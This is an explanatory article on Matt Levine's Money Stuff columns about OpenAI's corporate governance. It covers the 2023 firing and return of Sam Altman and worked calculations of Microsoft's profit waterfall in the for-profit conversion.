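# Matt Levine's Money Stuff columns on OpenAI: governance, the firing of Sam Altman and the for-profit conversion

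## The columns and the company structure they describe

Money Stuff is Matt Levine's weekday finance newsletter for Bloomberg Opinion. Between 2023 and 2025 he wrote repeatedly about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and by October 2024 investors valued it at $157 billion. Unlike in an ordinary company, the people who owned OpenAI's profits did not choose its directors. In many of the columns, Levine works out the consequences of this arrangement, including what the charity should receive if it gives up its claims.

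Before joining Bloomberg in 2013, Levine was a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz and then a banker at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on complex derivatives, according to Olunkwa's interview *Matt Levine* (2026). He discloses the Goldman job to readers, which is relevant because Goldman later advised OpenAI in its negotiation with Microsoft. More than 300,000 people receive the newsletter, according to Barry Ritholtz in the *Transcript* of another interview. Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025) opens with a typical subject, a New Jersey mall that has about five million visitors a year but whose lawyers argue that it is not in operation. OpenAI's legal description as a charity was similarly at odds with what everyone could see.

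The columns reached people concerned with AI safety because OpenAI's promise to develop AI safely was also a promise about its corporate structure, in which a charity's board could overrule the investors and stop the work. Judging that promise required experience reading deal documents. Levine's jokes and hypotheticals are easily repeated, and readers need to distinguish them from his claims. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted Levine's hypothetical about OpenAI's investors on his weblog three days after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), treated a $272 billion figure from a later column as an estimate, though Levine had based it on a number he assumed for illustration.

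### The main columns

An early item, which Willison quoted in May 2023, concerned shareholders who might sue companies for failing to warn them about AI. OpenAI's structure became a subject that November. These are the main columns, all by Levine, with the question each takes up:

- 20 November 2023, the column with the hypothetical that Willison quotes: if OpenAI built a superintelligence, paid investors their maximum return and said goodbye, what could they do about it?
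- 21 November 2023, *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*: whom does a charity's board answer to when its staff revolt?
- June 2024, a column that Willison also quotes: why does OpenAI keep producing new firms whose founders want to escape its commercial pressures?
- 15 July 2024, *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs*: could OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements earn a whistleblower a reward?
- 21 October 2024, *Who Owns OpenAI?*: how much ordinary stock is Microsoft's odd claim on profits worth?
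- 11 February 2025, *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*: Twitter's board had only to ask whether Musk's price was high enough, so what must OpenAI's board ask?
- 6 May 2025, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*: how does the structure work, and what would change?
- 6 October 2025, *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*: if a chip order from OpenAI adds about $78 billion to the supplier's market value, who should get the gain?
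- 13 October 2025, *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals*: how does a company raise money today against profits that lie in the future?
- 15 October 2025, *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*: what is OpenAI's revenue model?
- 1 December 2025, *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)*: what would a very capable AI advise a company to do for money?

Levine has continued to write about the subject since then. His June 2026 column *AI Builds Some Pyramids* starts from AI founders' wish to keep control away from outside investors and boards.

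### Levine's simple model, checked against OpenAI's account

In May 2025 Levine set out his "dumb simple model" of OpenAI. A nonprofit controls the organisation, and its mission is to build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, builds the models and sells them. The ownership of that company is complicated, because different investors have claims on different parts of its future profits. Until recently every claim was capped, so an investor would stop receiving profits after reaching a set total return.

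The model separates control rights (the legal power to appoint and remove directors and executives) from rights to profit. A reader can do the same with any unusual company by listing, for each entity, who appoints the people in charge and who receives the profit, and the two answers will probably differ.

OpenAI's *Our structure* agrees with the model on control, stating that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. Levine's wording makes building AGI the mission, whereas *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, points to the articles of incorporation, which commit the charity to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On that reading, OpenAI could fulfil its mission by letting someone else build AGI. OpenAI has also used wording like Levine's. A line from its older structure page,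 which Gwern preserves in a bibliography, gives the mission as building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone.

The words "until recently" in the model also matter, because the capped design already had exceptions by May 2025. The letter cites reports that investors in OpenAI's latest funding had made their money conditional on removing the cap, and Levine had guessed in October 2024 that Microsoft's newest $750 million was "probably more like common equity". The capped design ended on 28 October 2025 with the recapitalisation, which exchanged the layered profit claims for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit then took the name OpenAI Foundation.

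### The charity of 2015 and the company of 2019

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a public charity, legally OpenAI, Inc. A charity has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the sitting board fills its own seats. The directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to serve a particular purpose or group, in this case the charity's mission. In the item on nonprofit governance, Levine says the staff answer to the board and wonders whether the board answers to anyone except its own conscience. He leaves out the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who, as the open letter stresses, can enforce the directors' duty on the public's behalf.

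Donors gave the charity $130.5 million and got no claim on profits. From the start, though, Altman wanted the researchers to get more than a salary. In a 2015 message that the letter reproduces, he proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the people working on it receive "startup-like compensation."

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors would give. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company. It began as a limited partnership, in which the nonprofit managed the business as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners who contributed money or work for a share of the returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the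 limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Three of the eight directors at the time, Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, were employees of the partnership.

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each limited partner. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, as a host of the podcast Capitalisn't explained in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025). The nonprofit held the residual claim, which entitled it to all profit above the caps. OpenAI expected the nonprofit's share to be by far the larger part if the company succeeded.

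The profit caps changed over time. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new money, and the press later reported that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI has not confirmed that rise. If it compounds, a cap of 10 times the investment would become about 62 times after ten years (this calculation is not Levine's), and each year OpenAI would have to earn more before the nonprofit's residual claim paid out.

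### The holding entities, Microsoft and the staff

By 2023 Levine's single "for-profit company" was really several entities. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, describes the chain as it stood just before the recapitalisation:

| Entity | Who controls it | Who has a claim on its profits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Its own board | No private owner |
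| OpenAI GP LLC, a management entity | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, its sole owner |
| The holding company | OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit, employees and investors |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company | OpenAI GP LLC | The holding company and Microsoft |

The board controls the management entity, which controls the business. Money flows up from the business and is split at each level.

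The names can mislead anyone comparing documents from different years. According to the court filings behind Domdomegg's chart *OpenAI corporate structure*, the 2019 partnership changed its name to OpenAI OpCo in January 2023 and sits below OpenAI Global as an operating subsidiary. In a forum comment of November 2023, dragonwriter listed the same four entities but wrongly guessed that the partnership, missing from OpenAI's diagram, had become the holding company.

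Microsoft invested in OpenAI Global. It pledged $1 billion in 2019, and in January 2023 Bass reported a further $10 billion in *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*. By October 2024 the total was $13.75 billion. In return, Microsoft got a share of profits under a profit waterfall, a rule that divides profits into layers and sets each party's share of each layer. It had no power to appoint the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI once called Microsoft a "minority owner" and then changed the description to "minority economic interest", which Levine attributed to Microsoft's worry about antitrust regulators. The second phrase is also more accurate, because Microsoft had a large claim on profits but no control.

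Microsoft also had commercial rights. Fortune (2019) reported that it would be OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI could license its work but was not obliged to. According to Crouse, the nonprofit's board decides when AGI has arrived, and Microsoft's licences end at that point. *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, a November 2023 Stratechery article by the analyst Ben Thompson, describes the licence to everything short of AGI as perpetual, so the two accounts differ on whether Microsoft would keep the pre-AGI technology. In both accounts, Microsoft was the largest investor but could not choose the directors who decided where its rights stopped.

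Employees were in much the same position, with smaller sums. Instead of common stock, they held rights to a share of the profits, which Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* calls profit participation units. According to an email to former staff that Domdomegg cites, their vested units were held in Aestas Management Company, which invested in the holding company through a subsidiary. OpenAI GP LLC, the nonprofit's management entity, also ran Aestas as its director and executive officer. Since the units didn't trade on a stock market, employees looked to a tender offer, an arranged sale of their stakes to outside investors at a set price. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, employees were about to sell at a price that valued the business at $86 billion.

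### Two warnings to investors

The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, which Stratechery quotes, told investors that the company's duty to the mission comes before any obligation to generate a profit. It adds that the company "may never make a profit" and may spend all its cash on research without owing the investors anything. Unusually, the investors had agreed in advance that the managers could decline to pay them even if OpenAI succeeded. Not for Private Gain notes, in a follow-up to its letter, that the company's duty to the mission came from this contract. The nonprofit's own duty comes from charity law, which is harder to amend.

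The other warning concerned what might happen if OpenAI succeeded. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" in a world with AGI. If AGI transforms the economy, a large sum may buy little, or nothing that anyone still needs to buy. Levine joked in *Who Owns OpenAI?* that it gave him "physical pain" never to have told a Goldman client not to worry about a valuation on those grounds, and that Goldman would presumably put the line on the first page of its presentation for OpenAI.

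Few investors can have taken the word "donation" literally, since donors do not negotiate a return of up to 100 times the gift. The warnings are better evidence of what investors could not demand than of what they expected, and investors who valued the company at $157 billion plainly expected profits. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) later presented the arrangement as a defect because it did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

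### Asking the machine for money

In a 2019 interview, which Levine quotes at the start of *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*, Altman gave the best-known account of where the profits would come from. He said OpenAI had no revenue, no plans to make any and no idea how it might. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, and Altman agreed that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about startups.

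It was also close to official policy. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it said it hoped to work out how to create a return only after it had created safe AGI. But within months Brockman was describing licences for pre-AGI technology as a way to fund the work, and by November 2023 ChatGPT had brought in more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Stratechery.

Levine summarizes the plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money." He says in the December 2025 column that the sentence is his own, although AllMind's summary of *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* attributes it to Altman. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) treats the same story more seriously. It includes the idea of an AI so powerful that one could ask it how to make money among the stories that AI companies told while they urgently needed a product to sell. Altman's remark only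 partly fits that reading, because he volunteered that he had no revenue plan, which is an unusual thing to say in a sales pitch. But investors did put money in on those terms.

In October 2025 OpenAI was apparently moving into advertising, affiliate shopping links and pornography. Levine joked that a language model trained on the internet would come up with this if someone asked it for a business plan. The joke contrasts the promise of 2019 with these familiar ways of making money online. In December he returned to the question and tried to answer it from first principles. The column's title and its heading, "Circular AI rollup", suggest a plainer plan. A rollup buys up many small businesses in the same trade, and an AI company with a stake in those businesses partly owns some of its customers.

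## Working out who controlled OpenAI: the firing of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) reproduces the board's statement, which said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". By the following Wednesday he was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. In his columns that week Levine tried to explain how a board with full legal control could lose to people who had none.

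### From the vote to the return

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted on a 16 November video call to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. The outsiders needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

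Brockman quit in response, and the board asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to take over temporarily. Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* recounts that Altman visited the office on Sunday and set a 5 p.m. deadline for negotiations over his return. The deadline passed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. It also offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees.

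On Monday the staff sent the board an open letter threatening to leave unless it resigned and brought Altman back. Levine wrote that "virtually all" of them signed. Tynan's *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy* gave an early count of more than 600 of nearly 800 employees. Later that week RealClearBooks' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (2023) put the figure at at least 700 of 770, or about 91%. The employees also had money at stake in the pending tender offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

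The board gave way late on Tuesday. D'Angelo was the only one of the old directors to stay on, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Control on paper and control in practice

In his column of 20 November, Levine began his answer with the legal position. In a passage quoted in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023), he wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, then added, "But they have the money." Because the board controlled the legal entities, it could technically go on running OpenAI forever. But if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, he asked, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

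This reasoning adds two questions to the one about who appoints the people in charge: what can each party withhold, and how hard would it be to replace? Levine did not set his argument out as a table, and the entry on computing power is an addition to it, but for OpenAI that weekend the answers look like this:

| Party | Control rights | What it could withhold | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
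| The nonprofit's board | All of them | Altman's job | Easy: new directors were in place within days |
| Microsoft and other investors | None | Further money and, in Microsoft's case, computing power | Hard, at the scale OpenAI needed |
| The staff | None | Their labour | Very hard, if nearly all of them left together |
| Altman | One vote in six, until the board removed him | His leadership, and the staff who would follow him | The board tried two substitutes in one weekend |

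Most of the control rights are in the first row, and almost everything the company needed to operate is in the other rows. The board's vote count barely mattered after Friday. Even after Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter, the three outside directors still had a majority of the four remaining seats and could lawfully have kept Altman out.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable, since employees who resigned would otherwise have had to give up the tender offer and look for work. Microsoft also had less to lose than an ordinary investor because it had a licence to the pre-AGI technology. Stratechery pointed out at the time that Microsoft could have obtained most of what made OpenAI valuable by hiring its people, without buying the company. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it is unknown how many of the signatories would have moved to Microsoft.

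The hypothetical in the same column has the opposite outcome. Willison preserved its ending, in which OpenAI has a new chief executive and a benign superintelligence. The investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they agreed to the terms and have no legal recourse. The board writes them a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit. Soon nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

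Levine was joking about the end of capitalism, but the legal steps in his story are sound. The investors get more in the story than the operating agreement required, since it allowed the company to pay them nothing.

The written rules are decisive in the story because OpenAI has finished the work. It no longer needs more investment, and it can presumably spare a few researchers. In November 2023 it still needed both money and researchers, so the same rights gave the board much less power. The nonprofit's control would have been most valuable after OpenAI succeeded, if the board could keep it until then.

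### A mission that might require stopping

In his 21 November column, Levine briefly considers OpenAI as a charity with a staffing problem rather than as an $86 billion startup. He says that in many charities the staff care more about the mission than the directors do, because the staff work on it all day and the directors come to occasional meetings. But employees also have rent to pay. A charity that feeds the homeless may have to choose whether to spend its next dollar on food or salaries, and the board is there to manage that conflict.

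OpenAI's mission sharpened the conflict. Levine reads it as an instruction to build AGI first, but only if OpenAI can do so safely. To be first, the charity must hire talented, driven researchers, who will tend to be keener on AI than the mission calls for. People who are very nervous about AGI probably won't be the ones to build it. So the charity hires the enthusiasts and appoints a board to watch them. To the enthusiasts, the board then looks like outsiders interrupting work they don't understand.

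Staff who signed the letter complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine's answer was "Yes!", at least in principle. If the mission is to build AGI only when it is safe, and the AI turns out to be unsafe, someone has to "delete the code and burn down the building". That has to be the board, because the staff are too attached to the work and, in this case, also owned stakes that would become worthless.

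Sutskever described the conversation behind the complaint in an October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that at the time his own answer was "definitely" no. Levine had likewise written that the board's position was coherent in principle but might still be wrong about the facts.

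Levine guessed that he would bet on the staff being right about the facts, because he thought they knew what they were talking about even if they "kinda like building AI". His own account gives reason to discount their view, since they were about to sell their stakes and so were poor judges of whether the company should survive. Toner has since added that employees had been told the company would be ruined without Altman, and that many were afraid to oppose him. The signatures are therefore weak evidence about safety, though they are good evidence of what the staff would do.

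His other objection is harder to answer. If the board's purpose was to prevent a dangerous AI, destroying OpenAI probably wouldn't work, because competitors would "gleefully hire the staff", who would continue their research without a charity's board above them. This risk was already more than theoretical, since Microsoft had made its offer the night before the letter.

Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors briefly considered an alternative, a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. A merger would have used the board's legal power to put the company under different managers, but it would not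 have obliged researchers to stay.

### Should a board always fire a chief executive who lies to it?

Levine returned to the firing on 1 April 2025 in *Is DOGE Securities Fraud?*, an edition of Bloomberg's *Money Stuff*, after the *Wall Street Journal* published an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. By then he was writing more about concealment than about safety. He distinguished a good-governance model, in which the board supervises the chief executive and the shareholders supervise the board, from a good-CEO model, in which the chief executive is a visionary and the directors sit quietly and approve the pay. He thought either model could work, but that trouble came when people applied one where the other belonged.

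He is answering Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *OpenAI #12* a few days earlier that the board should fire the chief executive "pretty much no matter what" for lying to board members about other board members in order to gain control of the board. Mowshowitz had taken the same position in May 2024.

Levine replied, "No! Wrong! Not no matter what!" He would agree in the case of a normal company. At OpenAI, he joked, the directors who were lied about should apologise for having made the chief executive lie, and then leave. He sympathised with their mistake. They believed that they were the board of a charity with a dangerous mission and had to supervise the man carrying it out, and this was "formally true". Over about 48 hours, people they probably did not think of as shareholders persuaded them that they were the board of a hot startup run by a superstar.

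Mowshowitz mostly asks what the directors' duty was, while Levine asks what they had the power to do. They agree about the board's power, since Mowshowitz also thinks that its right to fire Altman now means very little in practice. Levine's closing argument goes further, saying that Altman "gets to lie to the board all he wants" if he is the difference between a valuation of zero and one of $300 billion. Some investors had supposedly marked their stakes down to zero while Altman was out, and OpenAI had just raised money at the higher figure.

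That is plausible as a prediction about startup boards, but it does not follow as a rule for a charity. The directors' fiduciary duty was to the mission, and a higher valuation serves the mission only if the money and the power go towards it. The zero may also reflect Altman's ability to take the staff with him rather than his talent. Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it, in which case the investors arrived at zero because of that threat.

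### Why the board fired him

In his first column on the firing, Levine guessed that the board feared a rogue AI and thought Altman was commercialising products such as ChatGPT too aggressively. Tynan quotes the passage, which Levine hedged with the word "apparently". Later evidence mostly suggests that the board was concerned about Altman's candour instead.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the result of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers as causes. According to Best of AI's summary of the announcement, *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, the firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion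 but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of Altman's return.

The former directors agree with the review about trust. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright. The board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invested in other AI companies (OpenAI says he earned no fees or profits from it). Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

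The best-known example concerns a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In Hagey's account, as Mowshowitz reports it, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board over the paper, but McCauley had not said this. According to the transcript in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, Toner said that the press had overplayed the episode and that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when it happened. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he had supported asking Toner to leave.

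Safety does come up in these accounts, because the directors felt misled about it. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. In one case from Hagey's article, Altman said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, since a board can have no particular objection to a product and still conclude that it can't supervise safety through a chief executive whose reports it doesn't believe.

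It also exposes a gap in the table above. Toner said Altman was the board's main source of information about the company, so he could withhold that as well. A commenter on the forum where a reader reposted the 21 November column made a similar point, objecting that Levine's contrast between staff and board was "not quite on point" because directors are legally responsible for keeping an organisation honest. Levine had described a quarrel over how cautiously to build AI, but the directors said they were having trouble finding out what was going on.

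Sutskever's testimony supports the charge against Altman but weakens some of the evidence for it. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of the stories with the people they concerned because it "didn't occur" to him, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". One section accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever said he had since realised that he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

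At the trial in May 2026 he confirmed the memo and, Reuters reported, testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. Toner, testifying by video, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected the description, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

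How much of the alleged lying took place is therefore still in dispute. There is much stronger evidence, from WilmerHale and two of the people who voted, that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him. There is no comparable evidence that they fired him for selling products too fast.

### Bad preparation or a bad structure?

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord said in Guest and Meaker (2023), *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". Levine attributes this to what the board lacked, but the directors may instead have had a usable power and used it badly.

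Mowshowitz makes this case even though he thinks the firing was justified. In his commentary on Toner's podcast, he points out that the directors had discussed removing Altman for weeks. He argues that they could have prepared a detailed explanation, collected statements from the executives who had complained, and avoided acting just before the tender offer. Instead they acted with "basically no explanation, no plan". He quotes Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, who thought that Altman's conduct was not serious enough to fire him, but that a board which did fire him owed everyone involved a clear and convincing reason.

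Toner says secrecy was necessary. The directors expected Altman to fight them if he heard anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. That explains their silence before the vote, but it explains less well their silence in the days afterwards, when Altman already knew. Hagey's article suggests that the directors also wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. But they did not explain the firing even to Murati, whom they had just put in charge and whose support they were counting on, and she turned against them.

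WilmerHale's findings fit this account. According to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), the board did not realise that firing Altman would "destabilize" the company, and it gave him no chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had considered the votes carefully, waiting until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", but he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". In terms of Levine's method, he had listed the control rights but not considered who could leave.

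Altman had also made mistakes. The board once had nine members, most of them loyal to him by Mowshowitz's count, but he let three allies leave without replacing them. A friendlier board would not have voted on his removal, and he might have lost the fight that followed if the board had prepared better for it.

If the board had explained the firing properly and had Murati on its side, more of the staff might have waited for the facts before signing the letter. That possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that the structure alone decided the outcome. But employees would still have had to weigh the explanation against the prospect of losing the tender offer. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, still signed the letter. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

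## Working out who owned OpenAI: the division of profits

Eleven months after Altman's return, OpenAI was preparing to become an ordinary for-profit company and had to settle how much of it Microsoft would own. Levine worked through the problem in his Money Stuff column of 21 October 2024, *Who Owns OpenAI?*, using figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. For most of its $13.75 billion investment, Microsoft held a claim on future profits instead of ordinary shares, and its percentage depended on the size of those profits.

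### The layers of Microsoft's claim

The waterfall had four layers:

| Layer of OpenAI's total profit | Microsoft's share | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | Earlier investors |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | Earlier investors and employees |
| From about $17.5 billion up to the cap | 49% | Employees 41%, other investors 8%, the nonprofit 2% |
| Everything above the cap | 0% | The nonprofit |

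Levine applies the layers to OpenAI's lifetime profits, so they do not restart each year. A share of profits is also worth something only if the company pays them out. In the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), employees had accepted the same warning as investors that it might not.

Levine did not know the cap on Microsoft's payments. Some early investors could receive 100 times their money, but for Microsoft that would have been almost $1.4 trillion, which he thought unlikely. He assumed ten times, or $137.5 billion, as a "plausible order of magnitude". Microsoft would collect about $13 billion from the 75% layer and need another $124.5 billion to reach the cap. At 49 cents of each dollar, that would take a further $254.1 billion of profit, so Microsoft's payments would stop once total profit reached about $272 billion.

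### One claim, many percentages

The table shows what Microsoft would receive at five levels of total profit. Levine did not calculate what the nonprofit would receive, so the last column is a separate calculation based on his assumptions, including that every other investor reaches its cap when Microsoft does.

| Total profit | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share | The nonprofit receives (not Levine's figures) |
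|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | 71% | $0.05 billion |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% | $2.8 billion |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% | $733 billion |

Levine chose $157 billion because investors had just valued OpenAI at that price. As a "crude approximation", he treated the valuation as the profit that OpenAI's owners could expect and ran it through the layers. His footnote gives Microsoft's column below, and the other two follow from the same percentages (amounts in billions, rounded):

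| Part of the $157 billion | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | The nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $0.194 | $0 | $0.2 | $0 |
| Next $17.3 | $13.0 | $4.3 | $0 |
| Remaining $139.5 | $68.4 | $68.4 | $2.8 |
| Total | $81.3 | $72.9 | $2.8 |

Microsoft's overall percentage is an average of the rates in the layers that the profit has reached. It starts at zero and climbs through the second layer, because each new dollar brings Microsoft 75 cents, which is more than its average so far. It peaks at about 74% when profit reaches $17.5 billion. After that, each new dollar brings only 49 cents, so the average falls slowly, to just over half at the cap. Beyond the cap, Microsoft's payment is fixed while the total profit keeps growing, and Levine points out that at $1 quadrillion its share rounds to zero.

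The nonprofit is in the opposite position, receiving less than 2% of the profit at $157 billion and 73% at $1 trillion. Almost all of that 73% comes from the residual claim above the cap, since the 2% share below the cap contributes only about $5 billion. The value of the nonprofit's stake therefore depended mostly on how likely OpenAI was to earn more than $272 billion.

### What the bankers would argue

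To replace the waterfall with common stock, Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on what percentage Microsoft would own. Levine's simplest method is to forecast the profits, see what fraction Microsoft would get and give it that fraction of the shares. At $157 billion, Microsoft would own 51.8% of the company. Levine called his maths "very crude" and said the parties could hire someone more sophisticated. Microsoft had already hired Morgan Stanley to advise it, and OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs.

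Microsoft's percentage of the profits falls as they grow, so its bankers had a reason to be pessimistic about OpenAI. Levine expected Morgan Stanley to argue that profits would be modest and that Microsoft therefore deserved about 75% of the stock. He expected Goldman to cite the "donation" warning, argue that profits would be "absolutely astronomical" and say that Microsoft should be happy with 10%.

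Both positions are hard to defend at their extremes. Microsoft gets close to 75% only if OpenAI earns about $17.5 billion in its entire existence, a strange forecast for a company that investors had just valued at nine times that amount. A 10% share requires total profits of about $1.4 trillion on Levine's assumed cap (neither calculation is his). In a footnote, Levine suggested that Goldman could also argue for a low share by claiming that OpenAI would probably never earn even $100 million, in which case Microsoft should get nothing, though he wrote that this "seems harder."

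Antitrust law gave both sides a reason to settle below half. Levine assumed that if Microsoft's bankers arrived at 54%, they would "round that down to 49%". At a valuation of $157 billion, those five percentage points are worth almost $8 billion. OpenAI had already stopped calling Microsoft a "minority owner". OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works* places that change just after British competition officials said they were preparing to investigate the alliance. OpenAI confirmed that the agreement itself had not changed. A stake in ordinary shares would be harder to play down with new wording, and on Levine's numbers the waterfall gives Microsoft more than half at every profit level from about $0.6 billion to $275 billion.

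### Did the waterfall have to go?

Levine also pointed out that OpenAI could become a for-profit company without changing Microsoft's claim. Microsoft would take its percentage of each layer, and the shareholders would own whatever was left. But anyone buying OpenAI's stock would have to value Microsoft's claim to work out what remained, which would make the stock harder to sell. Levine thought it better to negotiate the claim's value once and convert the claim into shares.

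Microsoft also had a say in the choice. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 in court filings from Musk's lawsuit. According to the memo, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over major decisions, including changes to the structure. Partners who had contributed a majority of the money had to agree, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these rights covered the later recapitalisation, although the company had "zero voting rights". Microsoft could therefore refuse to exchange its claim for too few shares, so the final percentage would depend on its veto as well as on forecasts.

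### Why one average figure is not enough

The main weakness of the $157 billion calculation is that a valuation averages many possible futures, and the waterfall does not treat them alike. Suppose OpenAI has a 15.7% chance of earning $1 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. Its average profit is still $157 billion. But Microsoft now has a 15.7% chance of receiving $137.5 billion, and the nonprofit has the same chance of receiving $733 billion. The table compares this with a certain profit and with an even bet (none of these calculations is Levine's):

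| Forecast, each averaging $157 billion | Microsoft's average payment | The nonprofit's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion for certain | $81.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| An even chance of $314 billion or nothing | $68.8 billion | $23.7 billion |
| A 15.7% chance of $1 trillion, otherwise nothing | $21.6 billion | $115 billion |

By Levine's method, Microsoft should own 52% of the company in the first case and 14% in the last. The nonprofit's share rises from 2% to 73%, even though the company's total value stays the same.

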